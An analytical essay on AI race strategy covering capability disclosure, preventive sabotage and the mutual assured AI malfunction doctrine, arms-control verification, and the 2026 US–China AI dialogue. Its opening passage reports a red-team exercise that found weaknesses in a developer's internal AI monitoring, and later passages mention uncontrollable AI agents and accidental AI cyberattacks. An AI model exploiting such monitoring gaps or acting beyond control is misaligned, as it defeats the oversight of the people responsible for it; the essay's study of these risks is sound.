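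Fudenberg and Koh cite a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as evidence that internal and public capabilities differ. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new weaknesses, so the company didn't fully know how well it was monitoring its own models.

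Even after a company releases a model, a rival or regulator that tests the public version may underestimate what employees can do with the same model. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often use internal "helpful-only" versions that they design to comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to run code on the company's servers, which a public chatbot can't do.

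Some evidence also suggests that hidden models speed up their owners' work. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported that staff who used Mythos Preview were four times as productive on average. AI progress probably didn't become four times faster, because experiments also need computing power and time. But even a modest speedup would weaken Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that every firm has the same top speed.

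### Are the leading developers close or far apart?

The effect of revealing capabilities depends partly on how close the rivals are. American developers were very close to one another in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, and the best models from xAI, Google and OpenAI scored within 25 points of that. By the usual formula for these scores, people would prefer the top model to the fourth only about 53 percent of the time. Chinese models were further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since 2023 they had trailed American models by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

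If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, publishing exact capabilities is more likely to make American developers cut back on safety than to make the United States and China do so. This depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Openness may be safer if the four leading companies expect to share the market for years, because a small lead won't decide much. It could be dangerous if they expect the first company to automate AI research to win everything.

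The comparisons also use released models. If an American developer has an internal model six months ahead of its public one, a Chinese developer that seems to be seven months behind is actually 13 months behind, unless it has a hidden model of its own. Four American companies whose released models seem equally capable might also have internal models that differ widely.

### Which disclosures help

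The three models can all be right, because they hide different things.

| Model | What is hidden | From whom | For how long | Effect of revealing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Its rivals, and in one case the team itself | Until the race is over | Often more dangerous, but can be safer when enmity is low |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How capable each state is | Its rival, and in one case the state itself | Until the race is over | Safer when luck matters, but can be more dangerous when small leads decide and enmity is high |
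| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast each firm has recently advanced | Its rival | A fixed lag | Makes restraint easier to sustain |

In the first two models, a team learns how strong its rival is, makes one choice and can't respond to what the rival does next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps watching and can start racing if its rival does, so each firm has a reason to hold back. Openness helps in this model because it exposes cheating sooner.

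One disclosure can have both effects. A report that a rival has kept to the agreed pace may also show that it is only a month behind. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could track its hidden progress. These evaluators could tell rivals whether the company had kept to the agreed pace without revealing how capable its model was. Rivals could then still retaliate against cheating, but they would learn less about how close the race was.

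Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use. They recommend giving the public summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. This would reduce the pressure to race, but a confidential report can't deter cheating in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe unless the regulator warns the rival or acts itself.

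Reports also have to arrive in time to give warning. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for only six weeks when it announced the model, so a quarterly report could have come too late. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

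## When fear of a future capability leads to sabotage or attack

A state that is losing an AI race can also try to stop the leader. It might corrupt the leader's training data, cut the power to its data centres or bomb them. Such *preventive action* is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The attacker is responding to a capability that doesn't exist yet, so it may never find out whether its rival could have built it.

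### Promises a stronger state would break

In the gas-field dispute, doubt about a capability led to fighting. Two states that agree on every fact can also fight if one is about to become much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, cites Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) as the standard account of this problem.

Suppose the gas field has ten years of income left and each side has an even chance of winning a war today. Next year one side will finish an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 90 percent, and both know it. A war costs each side a tenth of whatever income remains, and the winner keeps the field for good.

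If the declining state attacks now, it can expect half of the ten years' income, minus one year's income for the cost of the war, which leaves four years' worth. If it waits, the rising state might hand over all of this year's income to keep the peace. A year later, though, the declining state could expect only a tenth of the remaining nine years' income from a war, and the war would cost it the same amount. The rising state would then no longer have to offer it anything, so the declining state gets at most one year's income by waiting, compared with four by attacking.

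A lasting even split would give each side five years' income, which is better for both than a war. The rising state might sincerely promise such a split. But a year later, a war would be worth 7.2 years' income to it, compared with only 4.5 for keeping the promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it doesn't believe the promise. This is an example of the *commitment problem*, in which a state can't bind itself to keep a promise once it becomes stronger.

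The problem depends on the size of the shift. If the AI system raised the chance of winning only to 55 percent, the declining state could get up to 4.15 years' income by waiting, and the rising state could buy peace.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate its rivals. The risk is greater because, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, rivals would have to attack before the system is finished. Once it gave its owner a decisive advantage, they could no longer deter that owner.

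### How sure a state must be before it acts

Real governments don't know what the odds will be next year. Patell and Guest give a simple condition under which a state that fears domination by a rival holds back. It does so as long as p ≤ c/V, where p is the probability that the rival would turn aggressive, c is the loss from conflict now, and V is the loss from domination later.

Their formula assumes that the rival will certainly get the capability and that conflict will certainly prevent it. Both can be in doubt, so let r be the probability that the feared capability is real, u the probability that the rival would use it to dominate, and s the probability that an attack would stop it. L is the loss from domination, and C is the cost of acting, including any retaliation. A state that waits loses ruL on average. A state that acts pays C and still loses (1 − s)ruL on average. Acting is better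 when

C < s × r × u × L, or r > C / (s × u × L).

The table uses made-up costs, with L at 100 and u at 50 percent.

| Action | Cost (C) | Chance it works (s) | How sure the state must be that the capability is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 30% | 13% |
| Missile strike on data centres | 20 | 60% | 67% |
| Strike that would probably bring nuclear retaliation | 60 | 60% | Never worthwhile |

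A vague suspicion may be enough to prompt sabotage even when it is far from enough to prompt a war. But sabotage can do the saboteur much more harm if it is discovered. If the victim has a 50 percent chance of discovering it and would then inflict a loss of 20 in retaliation, C rises from 2 to 12, and the saboteur has to be 80 percent sure that its suspicion is correct.

### Hidden programmes and mistaken attacks

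The discussion so far has assumed that the rising state has a project, but states choose whether to start one. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine what happens when they can hide that choice. If everyone can see military investments, the threat of preventive war deters states from making them, and peace holds. If a state can hide its investments, it may hope to finish a weapon before anyone notices. Rivals who expect this may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. They illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

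Suppose a rival would lose 100 if another state finished a weapon, but can't see whether that state is building one. Attacking always works and loses the rival 20, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 20 percent. The state won't always build, because the rival would then always attack, and it won't always refrain, because the rival would then stop attacking and a hidden programme would be safe. In equilibrium, the state builds 20 percent of the time and the rival sometimes attacks, so four out of five attacks hit a state with no programme. If attacking loses the rival only 5, the state builds 5 percent of the time, and 19 out of 20 attacks are mistakes.

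Applied to AI, this suggests that covert sabotage would produce more mistakes than air strikes, because a government would need little evidence to try it. The analogy is imperfect, because rivals know that the leading AI countries have AI programmes but can't see whether one of those programmes is about to produce something dangerous.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM) and compare it to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might be able to dominate everyone else, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would have a reason to stop the project in either case.

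Under MAIM, a government that makes a bid for AI dominance expects its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds, just as a government that launches a nuclear attack under MAD expects one in return. Those rivals would watch for large amounts of computing power, chip purchases, new data centres and changes in what leading scientists are working on. The most alarming sign would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and build better successors.

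The threatened response can escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the model, its training data or the training process.
3. Cyberattacks openly disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect stability because they think sabotaging a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. If every government knows its bid for AI dominance would fail, none has much reason to make one. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also want governments to maintain this stability by explaining in advance how they would escalate, preparing cyberattacks, building data centres away from cities and learning to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

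MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a proposal. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. That forecast could be correct even if the result were a series of blunders rather than a stable peace.

### Can rivals see the danger in time?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes that could undermine MAIM. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage Chinese data centres, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or American spies might miss a new kind of model, and China would reach superintelligence first. A government that demands more evidence before acting will sabotage harmless projects less often but miss real threats more often.

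Even good monitoring would produce false alarms over time. Suppose two governments watch each other, and each has a 5 percent chance every year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 64 percent.

Counting chips and data centres could also be misleading. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But R1 mainly caught up with existing models at lower cost, so it is weaker evidence that a country could reach superintelligence unnoticed with few chips.

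A breakthrough might come too fast for intelligence agencies to confirm. A government that thought its rival was days away from one would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking immediately. The rival, expecting an attack, might strike first.

Dispersed development makes monitoring harder. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen laboratories building frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help verify what countries are doing once development needs less centralised computing. But these tools don't exist yet, and they might not be ready before the projects they are supposed to monitor.

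Spying can make the race worse, because the secrets that reveal how close a rival is may also help the spy's country catch up. Governments under threat of sabotage would have reason to understate their progress. In the gas-field example, a side that looked stronger got better terms, but under MAIM looking strong may attract an attack. A developer that exaggerates its model's capabilities to impress investors could therefore put its data centres at risk even if the model is ordinary.

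#### Red lines and retaliation

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD works partly because everyone knows what would trigger retaliation, whereas MAIM has no equally clear red line. The nearest equivalent is an intelligence recursion, but AI systems already help researchers build new ones. If their share of the work grows gradually, rivals may disagree about when the line has been crossed.

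Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, makes the related objection that a government can't threaten clearly if it can't describe the capability it wants to prevent or the signs that a rival is near it. She adds that a finished AI system isn't an advantage until the armed forces have learned to use it, which may take a long time. She thinks governments have a better chance of deterring particular military uses of AI, but allows that threats to power supplies, data centres and access to chips might still influence a rival's development plans.

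It is also unclear how much an attack would accomplish. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries be willing to bomb a data centre that violated an international moratorium. MIRI points out that the proposal assumes others can detect and stop AI progress before it produces smarter-than-human AI. MAIM depends on much the same assumption. An air strike can destroy computers, but copies of the model and the people who know how to build it may survive.

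The victim might also retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to MAIM's critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. It argues that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it makes sense to add measures that make those threats more stable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would end the threats, but it does less to address the problem of identifying dangerous projects. Governments that can't recognise a dangerous project will sabotage the wrong ones with or without a doctrine. Moving data centres away from cities would reduce the deaths from such mistakes, but wouldn't make the mistakes less frequent.

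### Would an AI lead be decisive?

Preventive war makes the most sense if the loss from waiting would be enormous. For a nuclear-armed state, that probably means losing the ability to retaliate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker would have to do at once to escape retaliation, and explains how AI-assisted research might help.

| Requirement | What AI-assisted research might provide |
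|---|---|
| Stop the target from launching on warning | Faster missiles, and software attacks that confuse or delay warning systems |
| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy missile silos | Fast, highly accurate missiles |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in space |
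| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Accurate low-yield warheads that would kill far fewer people |

Pimpale thinks these have stayed out of reach mainly because of cost. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The other side can then add missiles much more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. Defence would become the cheaper side if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, but that would be a hundredfold cut. Pimpale forecasts that AI could reduce military development and manufacturing costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The defender would gain even less if the rival's AI made its missiles cheaper too.

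Fearon, who contributed an essay on the nuclear revolution to the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is more sceptical. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at finding its forces, which would make it a "fog of war machine" and help nuclear deterrence survive. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead in AI quickly.

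#### Why the holder might not trust it

Even if the capability existed, its owner would have trouble knowing it worked. Suppose the target has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, it has only a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.9 percent success rate against each.

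Nobody could easily confirm a rate that high. An attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a single failure to be 95 percent confident of it. A navy can practise tracking submarines in peacetime, but it can't rehearse sinking a rival's whole fleet within minutes. Simulations would help only if they correctly modelled the rival's secret countermeasures. Missile defence would lower the required success rate, but the attacker couldn't fully test it against real nuclear retaliation either.

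The holder would need near certainty before using the capability, but a modest suspicion might be enough to change a rival's behavior. Pimpale expects belief in the danger alone to lead governments to build more nuclear weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

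### Why a preventive attack may be unlikely

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end and a RAND group led by Zachary Burdette near the low end. Burdette and colleagues titled their 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. Air strikes might do more damage, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research. In the earlier condition, r is low and C is very high.

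This could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, since the United States already took that risk in the Cuban missile crisis. They also worry that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war, even if neither side planned a preventive attack.

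Katzke and Futerman think a government might persuade itself that a limited attack would stay limited, because the victim would also want to avoid nuclear war. They say a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project or believe they can win. But they assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and someone who rejects that assumption can accept most of their reasoning and still expect no war.

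The case against preventive war applies less to covert sabotage. Leaders who would never bomb a nuclear power's data centres might still pay an employee to corrupt a training run, particularly if they thought they could deny it.

### Reassuring a frightened rival

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could reduce the fear that leads to preventive action. They want the country to show *restraint*, which means convincing rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. They describe two obstacles to doing so.

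The *power-shift problem* is that a promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A penalty for breaking the promise that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. The *type-shift problem* is that the people who make the promise may change their minds or lose office. A rival might trust the current president and still fear the next one, or expect near-total power to corrupt either.

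In the model, a government can't prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 from domination while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would spend up to 10 to avoid the war, and the aggressive one up to 110, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate later. The aggressive government would therefore match any payment the restrained one was willing to make, so the rival couldn't tell from the payment which kind of government it faced.

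A penalty for breaking the promise can work if it is at least as large as the gain from domination, in this case 100. One suggestion is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But a dominant United States might be able to take them back by force.

*Foreclosure guarantees* would go further by making domination impossible or extremely difficult. The United States might build AI systems that lack the skills needed for domination or reliably refuse to help with it. A rival would have to verify that every known system had these limits and that no secret system existed. It would also have to worry that ordinary AI research might produce weapons, or that a restricted model might help build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest also consider *active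 shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would reassure rivals only if they made up a large enough part of the American arsenal and nobody could trick them into detecting an attack that hadn't happened.

Reassurance is very hard if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that Washington would use it against them, and these doubts make reassurance easier. For the missile strike in the earlier table, a rival that is sure the capability is real will hold back only if it puts the chance of aggression below 33 percent. If it thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the capability is real, that threshold rises to 83 percent. Reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

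A company that proves its model works reduces a rival's doubt about what the American government could do, because the rival may not distinguish the company from the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power. Some reassurances could backfire by reducing the same doubt. If the Pentagon announced new limits on secret AI weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close, although Patell and Guest think this risk is probably smaller than the benefit.

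Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility that states could deliberately build trust. A rival that has enough doubt about the capability can also refrain from sabotage or attack without trusting the United States very much.

Two proposals from RAND researchers rely on making states less vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to weaken the belief that whoever comes first will win everything. A country that can survive coming second has less to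 lose by waiting. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects being easy to sabotage. If the United States protected its data centres well enough, covert sabotage would no longer be an easy option for China, which would have to accept the American lead or try something more violent.

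## Negotiating limits on a capability that is hard to inspect

Rivals who fear each other's AI projects could also agree to limit them. Both would spend less on racing and on guarding against sabotage, and neither would have to trust the other if inspectors could reliably catch cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom make such agreements about any weapon because inspectors learn too much. An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it has no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Even a state that is complying may therefore refuse inspections thorough enough to reassure its rival.

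### The condition for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an inspecting state watches another that might secretly arm. Under a deal, the watched state promises not to arm, and the inspecting state gives it better terms in their dispute. The deal has to meet two requirements. Under the *transparency requirement*, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it. Under the *security requirement*, monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

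A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how these requirements can clash. Suppose two states are considering a ban on new military AI models, and the ban would be worth 20 to each compared with racing. The inspected state could secretly build a model, which would be worth 50 to it if nobody noticed. If inspectors noticed, the race would resume and both states would get 0. When the inspectors' chance of noticing is d, cheating is worth 50(1 − d) on average, so complying is at least as good when d is 60 percent or more.

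The inspecting state could use what its inspectors learn to attack the other state's data centres. Its payoff from attacking is 80d − 20, where d rises with the thoroughness of inspections, because more thorough inspections reveal more about the targets. Attacking is worth more than the deal once d passes 50 percent. Inspections good enough to prevent cheating would therefore tempt the inspecting state to attack, so the two states keep racing although both would prefer a ban that held.

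Write s for what the deal is worth to each side, g for the value of undetected cheating, c for the cost of an attack and e for what an attack would gain after perfect inspections. A deal is possible when

1 − s/g ≤ (s + c)/e.

The left side is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and the right side is the highest that the inspected state can safely allow. In the example they are 60 and 50 percent, so no chance of detection meets both conditions. If inspectors learned less about the targets and e fell from 80 to 50, the right side would rise to 80 percent, and any chance of detection between 60 and 80 percent would work.

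Paying the inspected state to comply wouldn't save the original deal. Suppose it received 10 unless inspectors caught it cheating. The minimum chance of detection needed for compliance would fall to 50 percent, but the deal would be worth only 10 to the inspecting state. That state would want to attack once d passed about 38 percent.

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never gives a false alarm. This assumption is optimistic for AI, because a permitted project may look like a banned one. If inspectors in the example wrongly accused a compliant state 10 percent of the time, complying would be worth only 18, and the minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise to 64 percent.

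Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Fear of cheating alone therefore can't explain an arms race. States can also do without inspectors if they can watch each other well enough from outside. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit this way than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships.

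### What inspectors could check about AI

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this trade-off to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covered. Neither would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting one. A leader that expected this would have no reason to warn its rival.

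How hard a technology is to inspect depends partly on how closely its military version resembles its civilian one. Daley takes two examples from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A missile silo is large, fixed in place and has no civilian equivalent, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large AI data centres fall between the two. They are easy to find because they need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power and cooling, but the same building may serve both chatbot customers and an intelligence agency.

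The table shows what inspections might achieve. The rows on chips, power and training runs draw on Daley, and the others are inferences from how developers build and test models.

| What inspectors check | What they learn | What else leaks | When they would find a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in declared data centres | How much computing power is available for training | Supply bottlenecks and which sites do national-security work | At the next count, or never if the chips are at a secret site |
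| Electricity use | Whether a site is running at full scale | How reliable the site is and how quickly the state can expand its computing | Within days, though training can look much like serving customers |
| Large training runs | When a run starts and how much computation it uses | The developer's methods and timetable | During the run if monitoring is continuous, otherwise possibly after it |
| Declared tests | How one version of a model did on agreed tasks | Ways of attacking software, and flaws nobody has repaired | At the next test, unless the developer submits a weaker version |
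| A model's full abilities | A minimum, since a better tester might get more out of it | The developer's best techniques | Perhaps only after someone uses the model |
| Secret copies | Where the declared copies are | How the developer stores and protects them | Perhaps never |
| Later improvements | What the model was like on the day of the inspection | Research plans | At the next inspection, if the developer shows the new version |

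The last column matters because a finished model is easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but watching a company delete a model doesn't rule out copies they don't know about. As Daley puts it, a system that detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Suppose inspectors read a data centre's logs every 90 days and a banned run takes 60. If the run starts the day after a visit, the company will have about a month to copy the model before the next one.

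A limit on computation can also become outdated while everyone obeys it. If better methods each year halve the computation needed to train a given model, after three years a run at the limit produces a model that would have needed eight times the limit when the states signed. Developers can also improve a finished model without another large run by letting it use more computation on each problem. Several companies could split a run into pieces that each stay below the limit, so inspectors would have to work out which pieces belonged together.

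Nobody has an instrument for inspecting AI that compares with those used in nuclear arms control. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Researchers are trying to work out what an AI model can do by studying its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet provide evidence that AI experts would generally accept. An agreement would therefore have to limit the computing power that goes into a model, which is a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

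### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Chips might be able to report on their own use without giving away a developer's methods. One possible tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical way to prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre might use one to show that a run stayed below the limit.

Daley points out that such a proof limits only what the proof itself reveals. A rival could compare a year of these reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. It could also keep the reports and analyse them later with better AI. He wants any monitoring system to be *filterable*, meaning that the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected and kept, and confirm that they got the answer they needed without learning its other secrets. Recent research has measured and reduced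 leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he doesn't think it shows that secrets would be safe from a determined state under a whole treaty.

Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. The rival then demands more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis software can add to the problem because it finds secrets as well as violations. In the earlier example, if better software raised e from 80 to 100, the highest safe chance of detection would fall from 50 to 40 percent. But software that got better at catching violations without revealing more about targets would lower e and make a deal easier. Daley gives no measurements to show which effect is larger for AI.

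Governments also have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven, though neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with opponents citing every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement can't work.

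He suggests that scientists from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments settle on positions. An international group did this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its work in the test-ban treaty. The process took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

### Agreements without inspection

States that can't agree on inspections can instead limit how they use a capability, while leaving each other free to have it. They might promise not to use AI against hospitals. Neither side has to reveal secrets to make such a promise, and the victim would notice if it were broken, though they might not know who broke it. But the promise works only as long as each side fears retaliation, and it does little to reassure a government that thinks its rival may soon be too strong to punish.

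Some limits on use are nearly as hard to check as limits on possession. If two states promise that a person will approve every major attack, an observer who sees missiles in the air can't tell whether someone approved the launch. Records might show whether someone did, but sharing them would also reveal how the attacker's command system works.

An incident channel requires even less of each side. It lets one government warn another about an AI accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo thinks the US and China would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

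A phone call wouldn't prove that such an attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered it could make the same call. The caller would be more convincing if it also explained how to stop the AI agent, since a deliberate attacker would give up whatever it hoped to gain, while a government whose agent attacked by accident would lose little. But instructions for stopping an agent may reveal how it works, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

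Reciprocal steps limit how much either side can lose if the other cheats. Suppose two states divide the earlier deal, worth 20 to each, into ten stages worth 2 each, and cheating at any stage gains 3 more than complying. A state that cheats at the first stage gains 3 but loses the 18 it would have received from the remaining stages. At the last stage, it has no future gains to lose by cheating. Its rival can foresee this and may stop one stage earlier, and the same reasoning, repeated for each earlier stage, can prevent the deal from starting. A series with no fixed end avoids this problem, but each side still has to see what the other has done, so reciprocal steps suit public actions, such as closing a data centre, better than promises about secret research.

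#### Trading away something that may not exist

A government might offer money or trade concessions to a rival that gives up a dangerous model. Suppose the model, if it exists, is worth 60 to the rival, and its removal is worth 100 to the government. If the government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model exists, it will pay at most 50. A rival with a real model would refuse that offer, and only a bluffer would accept. Once the government realises this, it offers nothing, which is an example of what economists call *adverse selection*.

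Suppose a buyer values the removal of a dangerous model at 100 but is only 70 percent sure that the holder has one. The buyer can offer 65, which a holder with a real model and a bluffer would both accept, though the bluffer gives up nothing. Others then have a reason to claim that they have dangerous models too. A holder with a real model can also take the money and keep a copy. The buyer is safer paying for something it can see, such as chips shipped out of the country, although a holder could give up those chips and keep a model it had already trained.

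### Exaggerating before talks and hiding afterwards

A state has reason to overstate its strength before negotiating limits and to understate it once the limits apply. Suppose a treaty requires each state to halve the number of chips it uses for secret military AI. A state with 40,000 chips could claim to have 100,000, then meet its limit of 50,000 while adding 10,000. A state that really has 100,000 does best by declaring 40,000 when the treaty takes effect, because it then removes only 20,000 and keeps 80,000.

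A state that exaggerates its capabilities during negotiations can make its later, honest declarations look false. If it claimed 100,000 chips during the talks and then truthfully declares 40,000, it seems to be hiding 60,000. A company could create the same problem for its government by boasting to investors about a model that a treaty later bans. Inspectors who can't find the advertised ability may conclude that the company has hidden it.

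Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, faced a similar difficulty. Coe and Vaynman write that it had previously hidden them so well that American intelligence agencies weren't surprised to find no direct evidence and concluded that the programmes were continuing. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

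States may also delay talks in the hope of better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a conflict between the shared benefits of an agreement and each side's wish for the best deal it can get, an idea it traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. A government that expects to have a stronger model in six months may prefer to negotiate then, and its rival may think the same. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, says that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

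### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China began to set up an arrangement without inspections. Their officials discussed AI during economic consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time, as *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted.

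After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel. The announcement also didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

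The two governments described the arrangement differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the arrangement an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

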